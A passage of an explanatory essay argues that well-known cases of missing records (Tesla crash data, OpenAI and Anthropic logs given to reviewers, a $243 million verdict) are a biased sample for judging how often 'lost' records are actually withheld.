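These cases are not a sound basis for estimating how often a missing record is being withheld. They are well known partly because someone eventually found or saw the evidence, and an outsider can recover a hidden record but not one that no longer exists. Suppose that in 100 lawsuits a company says its crash data is lost. This is true in 80 of them, and in the other 20 the company still has a copy. If outsiders recover the data in five of those 20, people who read about those five might conclude that "lost" always means "withheld", when it does in only 20 of the 100 lawsuits.

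The companies are also unusual. Tesla, OpenAI and Anthropic have sophisticated logging, and OpenAI and Anthropic chose to give reviewers access. A developer with worse records or more to hide might not have. None of the cases involves a small firm whose software had nowhere to enter an approval, or an employee who gave permission by telephone and forgot to write it down. Such gaps may be far more common, but they rarely lead to a $243 million verdict or a published investigation, so there is little chance to find out what actually happened.
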